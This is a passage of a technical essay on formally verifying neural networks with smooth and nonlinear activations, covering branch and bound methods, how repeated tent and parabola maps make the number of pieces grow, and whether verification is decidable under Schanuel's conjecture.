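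Mistakes are easy to make in these cases, even for tanh. The appendix by Vertovec and colleagues uses the tangent at the left end as the lower line for tanh on an interval that contains zero. This is a valid lower bound from −1 to 2, but not from −0.1 to 3, where the line reaches 2.97 at the right end and tanh is only 0.995. That line would fail the four-point check. The error may affect only the printed formula, but if the software uses the same rule, the researchers would have to repeat their tanh proofs.

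### Functions that break the rule

Many current networks use activations that aren't S-shaped, such as GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and SiLU, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. Both are unbounded and dip below zero before they rise.

| Function | Inflection points | Other departures from the S shape |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | ±√2, about ±1.41 | falls to −0.17 near x = −0.75; unbounded |
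| SiLU | about ±2.40 | falls to −0.28 near x = −1.28; unbounded |
| Sine | every multiple of π | rises and falls forever |
| Product xy | not defined for two variables | bends upward in one direction and downward in another at every point |

GELU and SiLU complicate verification only a little, since a verifier can use three zones where tanh needs two. Sine is harder because the number of inflection points depends on the width of the interval, and an interval 100 wide contains about 32.

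Cutting tanh at its inflection point gives two halves that each bend only one way, but no cut does this for the product xy. Along the line y = x, the product equals x² and bends upward, while along y = −x it equals −x² and bends downward. The same happens around every point, so cutting the surface into smaller pieces reduces the error but leaves each piece bending both ways.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain such products in their attention layers. They also contain softmax, which turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one score x varies, its weight is e^x/(e^x + c), where c is the sum of the exponentials of the other scores. This is a sigmoid with its inflection point at x = ln c. When the other scores vary too, c changes and the inflection point moves, so a rule that depends on knowing its location can't be used.

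### Branch and bound for any curve

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) respond with a framework called GenBaB in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. GenBaB picks a unit with loose bounds, splits that unit's input interval and bounds each part separately. Chevalier and colleagues list sigmoid, tanh, sine, GELU and products of two variables among the functions GenBaB covers.

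GenBaB has to choose which unit to cut and where to cut it, and both choices are simpler for ReLU networks. Recomputing the whole network's bounds for every candidate unit would be slow, so GenBaB estimates the improvement from linear bounds it already has. A ReLU has an obvious cutting point, the kink at zero, but a smooth curve doesn't, so Shi and colleagues calculate good cutting points in advance and store them in a lookup table.

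On the interval from −1 to 2, the inflection point is not the best place to cut tanh, even though each half then bends only one way. The table gives the largest gap between tanh and either of its bounding lines. The lines follow the usual rules, with tangents at the midpoint where the rules allow a choice.

| Cut | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| none | 0.72 |
| at the inflection point, z = 0 | 0.34 |
| at the midpoint, z = 0.5 | 0.19 |

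Cutting at zero leaves a part 2 units wide, and the width matters more here than the mixed bending of the other part.

Cutting can produce a very large number of parts. If a verifier has to cut each of 20 units once and consider every combination, it has about a million subproblems to solve. This is evidently manageable for many networks, since GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2023 and 2024 verification competitions. The limits are clearer in the stability proofs by Li and colleagues, where two extra state variables increased the same verifier's running time from seconds to most of a day. Those proofs cut the region of states rather than the inputs of individual units, but the number of parts grows in the same way.

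### A thousand bends from twenty units

All these methods treat one activation at a time. The function that results from stacking layers can be far more complicated than any of its parts. The standard example is the tent map,

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½),

which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then returns to 0 at x = 1. Each half of the input range covers the whole output range. If the output goes into a second copy of T, that copy therefore runs through its complete shape twice, once forwards and once backwards. The result has two peaks and four straight pieces. Every further copy doubles both numbers, so k copies give 2^k pieces and 2^(k−1) peaks. (The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives 2^k peaks, which is twice too many, since a single tent has one.)

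The doubling doesn't depend on kinks. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, showed that it happens for any continuous function that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 and then falls steadily back to 0. The parabola 4x(1 − x) is one such function. Another is

6.15 · (tanh x + tanh(1 − x) − tanh 1),

where 6.15 is rounded from the value that makes the peak exactly 1. It needs only two tanh units.

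Applying the parabola k times gives a polynomial of degree 2^k, which has 2^k − 1 peaks and valleys between 0 and 1 and exactly one inflection point between each neighbouring pair.

| Copies | Straight pieces of the tent map | Peaks and valleys of the parabola | Inflection points of the parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,022 |
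| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,574 |

A rectangle that follows the repeated parabola has a transition point at every peak and valley, where its path is horizontal. This gives 1,023 transition points at k = 10 and over a million at k = 20. These counts equal the bound, which is one more than the number of inflection points. A regular hexagon would have three times as many transition points for k above 1.

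Every assumption of the active corner method still holds, since the path is a polynomial, its slope varies continuously and the number of transition points is finite. But the formula has to include a check for each transition point. For a single obstacle with known coordinates, a computer could evaluate a million checks quickly, but proving the formula takes much longer. The certificates by Kheterpal and colleagues took up to 65 seconds each for paths of at most five segments. At 10 seconds per segment, a path with a thousand segments would take nearly three hours, and one with a million about four months. With symbolic coefficients, the software would also have to consider the possible orders of the transition points, and it already failed on a Dubins path with only a few.

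The tent map causes the same trouble, but through the joins between its pieces. The pieces are straight and steep, so they have no transition points, and the map has no inflection points in the usual sense because its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. But the method also checks the polygon at every join, and composing ten copies of the map produces 1,023 joins.

### Time adds depth too

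A policy with few layers can also produce such a function. In the notation of Li and colleagues' tutorial, if f describes the plant and π the policy, one step of the closed loop takes the state x to g(x) = f(x, π(x)). Two steps give g(g(x)), and fifty steps give a function that applies the policy fifty times.

Suppose a robot's position x is between 0 and 1, and its controller moves it by 3x − 4x² at each step, so its new position is 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, the robot's position as a function of where it started has 1,023 peaks and valleys, even though the controller is quadratic. Most closed loops also have no formula for the state after n steps that is simpler than the full composition. In continuous time there may be no formula at all.

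Some questions about this robot are easy despite the bends. If x is between 0 and 1, then so is 4x(1 − x), so the robot never leaves that range. Proving this requires checking one step rather than a thousand pieces. Control envelopes, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions also need only an inequality about a single step, so their proofs don't have to account for the growth over time. A question like "from which starting points is the robot within 0.01 of the charger after exactly ten steps?" has no such shortcut, because the answer may consist of hundreds of separate intervals.

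Not every closed loop becomes more complicated with time. The tent map doubles the number of pieces each time it is applied because it stretches each half of the range to twice its length. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) points out that multiplying the tent by any number below ½ stops the doubling. With a factor of 0.4, the first output is at most 0.4, so the second copy uses only its rising half. The composed function keeps its single peak, which shrinks with every copy. A controller that brings a system to rest must eventually shrink differences between states, so it should be closer to this case than to the full tent. It may first stretch them for a while, as when a car swerves around an obstacle.

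### How many pieces networks have

Telgarsky used the tent map to show that extra width cannot always make up for less depth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, for every sufficiently large L, some ReLU network with about L² layers and L² units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most L layers and 2^L units can approximate with an average error below 1/32 over the interval from 0 to 1.

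The target function applies the tent map L² + 2 times, so it has 2^(L²+2) linear pieces. A shallower network with L layers and 2^L units can have at most about 2^(L²) pieces, a quarter as many, so it must be linear across many of the target's peaks and valleys.

Depth has a similar effect with more inputs. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar et al., 2014) proves that the maximum number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. For one input and three layers of 64 ReLUs, the maximum is at least 64³, or about 262,000, compared with 193 for a single layer of the same 192 ReLUs.

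These results describe what a network can do with carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick proved that for a network with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, adds that this holds at any depth. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick report that the number of pieces stays far below the maximum throughout training, even on tasks where more pieces would help.

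The sawtooth functions also require unusual weights. Composing ten copies of the tent map gives slopes of ±1,024. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) notes that the slopes of Telgarsky's functions grow exponentially with depth, and *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* proves that the weights, by its measure of size, must grow exponentially too. A function on [0, 1] whose slope stays between −10 and 10 can't swing between 0 and 1 more than ten times. It can still have any number of small ripples, but these cause only small errors in a linear relaxation. Counting pieces therefore overstates the difficulty when most of the kinks are slight.

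This is a good answer to the fear that every deep network behaves like a repeated tent map, but it is less reassuring for a verifier that has to cover a whole region of states. For a network with N ReLUs and n inputs, where N is greater than n, the survey gives an average number of pieces of at most the order of

(TN)ⁿ / n!,

where T is a constant that depends on the weights. If T were 1, a policy with 4 inputs and 128 ReLUs could have about 11 million pieces. That is tiny compared with the 2¹²⁸ conceivable on/off combinations, but it is still a lot to examine one by one. With 12 inputs and 192 ReLUs, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁸. The number of inputs then matters much more than the number of layers. An average also guarantees nothing about the particular network on an engineer's desk.

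Trained policies have received less attention. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes itself as the first detailed study of the question, measures how densely the pieces lie along a policy's paths through its state space. According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), that density fell during training. This suggests that policies don't improve by dividing the states they usually visit into ever finer pieces. However, the measurement covers only states that the policy visits, and a safety proof has to cover the whole region.

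Engineers can also train networks directly for simplicity. *SEEV* does this with a penalty on boundary pieces, and the navigation controller was trained on whole sets of states. Both methods make training less likely to produce a network close to the worst case for its size, though they don't change that worst case.

### What an algorithm can decide

Even a small network with few bends may be beyond exact methods, depending on its activation. Exact methods can handle ReLU networks in principle, because Tarski's arithmetic can express y = max(0, x) as "x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x < 0 and y = 0". If the plant's equations are polynomials and it moves in discrete steps, Tarski's method can decide any safety question about a fixed number of steps, even with braking power, vehicle width and the network's weights left symbolic. But its running time is doubly exponential, which makes this hopeless in practice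 for all but tiny networks.

Tanh is outside that arithmetic, because tanh x = (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1). Tarski asked whether his result could be extended to the exponential function, and nobody has settled the question. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac and colleagues (2023) showed that an algorithm that could verify every network built from sigmoid, tanh and ReLU units exists if and only if there is an algorithm that decides real arithmetic with the exponential.

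Exact equality is hard to prove. A program can prove that two numbers are different by computing enough digits of each. But if they agree to a million digits, they might be equal or might differ in the next one. Polynomials don't have this problem, because a program can calculate in advance how close two different roots can be. For expressions with exponentials, nobody has proved a general limit of this kind.

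Schanuel's conjecture would remove the obstacle. Under the conjecture, if the numbers a₁, …, aₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers a₁, …, aₙ, e^(a₁), …, e^(aₙ) have no polynomial relation with rational coefficients between them. Roughly, this means that exponentials satisfy no unexpected equations. The conjecture is far from proved. Applied to 1 and iπ, it implies that e and π have no such relation, but nobody has proved even that e + π is irrational.

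Macintyre and Wilkie proved that if Schanuel's conjecture is true, real arithmetic with the exponential is decidable. *On Decidability of Time-bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* (2020) states a version that also includes sines and cosines over bounded ranges. This version would cover a robot arm with a tanh controller for a fixed number of discrete steps. It doesn't cover the exact form of GELU, which uses the cumulative normal distribution, an integral that can't be written with exponentials alone.

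Some cases need no conjecture. *Verisig* (2018) proves that the question is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights, and for deeper sigmoid networks up to a small tolerance δ. Because the sigmoid s satisfies s′ = s(1 − s), Verisig can replace each unit with a small differential equation and treat the network as part of the plant.

Even without an exact procedure, dividing a closed box finely enough eventually settles any inequality that holds by some margin throughout the box or fails by some margin somewhere in it. The open question concerns only inequalities that hold throughout the box but whose two sides are equal at some point. In stability proofs, this happens at the equilibrium, so the proofs exclude a small region around it.

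### Each failure can occur without the others

Kinks, bends and exponentials are separate obstacles, and a network can have any one of them alone.

| Function | Derivative everywhere? | Pieces or bends after k copies | Exact procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent map × 0.4 | no | 2 pieces | yes |
| Tent map | no | 2^k pieces | yes |
| 4x(1 − x) | yes | 2^k − 2 inflection points | yes |
| tanh x | yes | 1 inflection point | yes for k = 1; for larger k, yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true, otherwise unknown |

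A missing derivative affects methods that use rates of change, such as barrier functions and the mean value bounds for robot arms, but not the case analysis for ReLU networks, which works with the pieces directly. Replacing the ReLUs with tanh units restores the derivative, but the network can no longer be expressed in Tarski's arithmetic. Replacing them with squares, as in 4x(1 − x), makes the network smooth and polynomial, but the degree can double with every layer. No choice of activation by itself prevents the number of bends from growing. How many bends a proof must handle depends on how strongly the trained weights stretch their inputs, and on whether the proof has to cover the composed function or can work from a single step.
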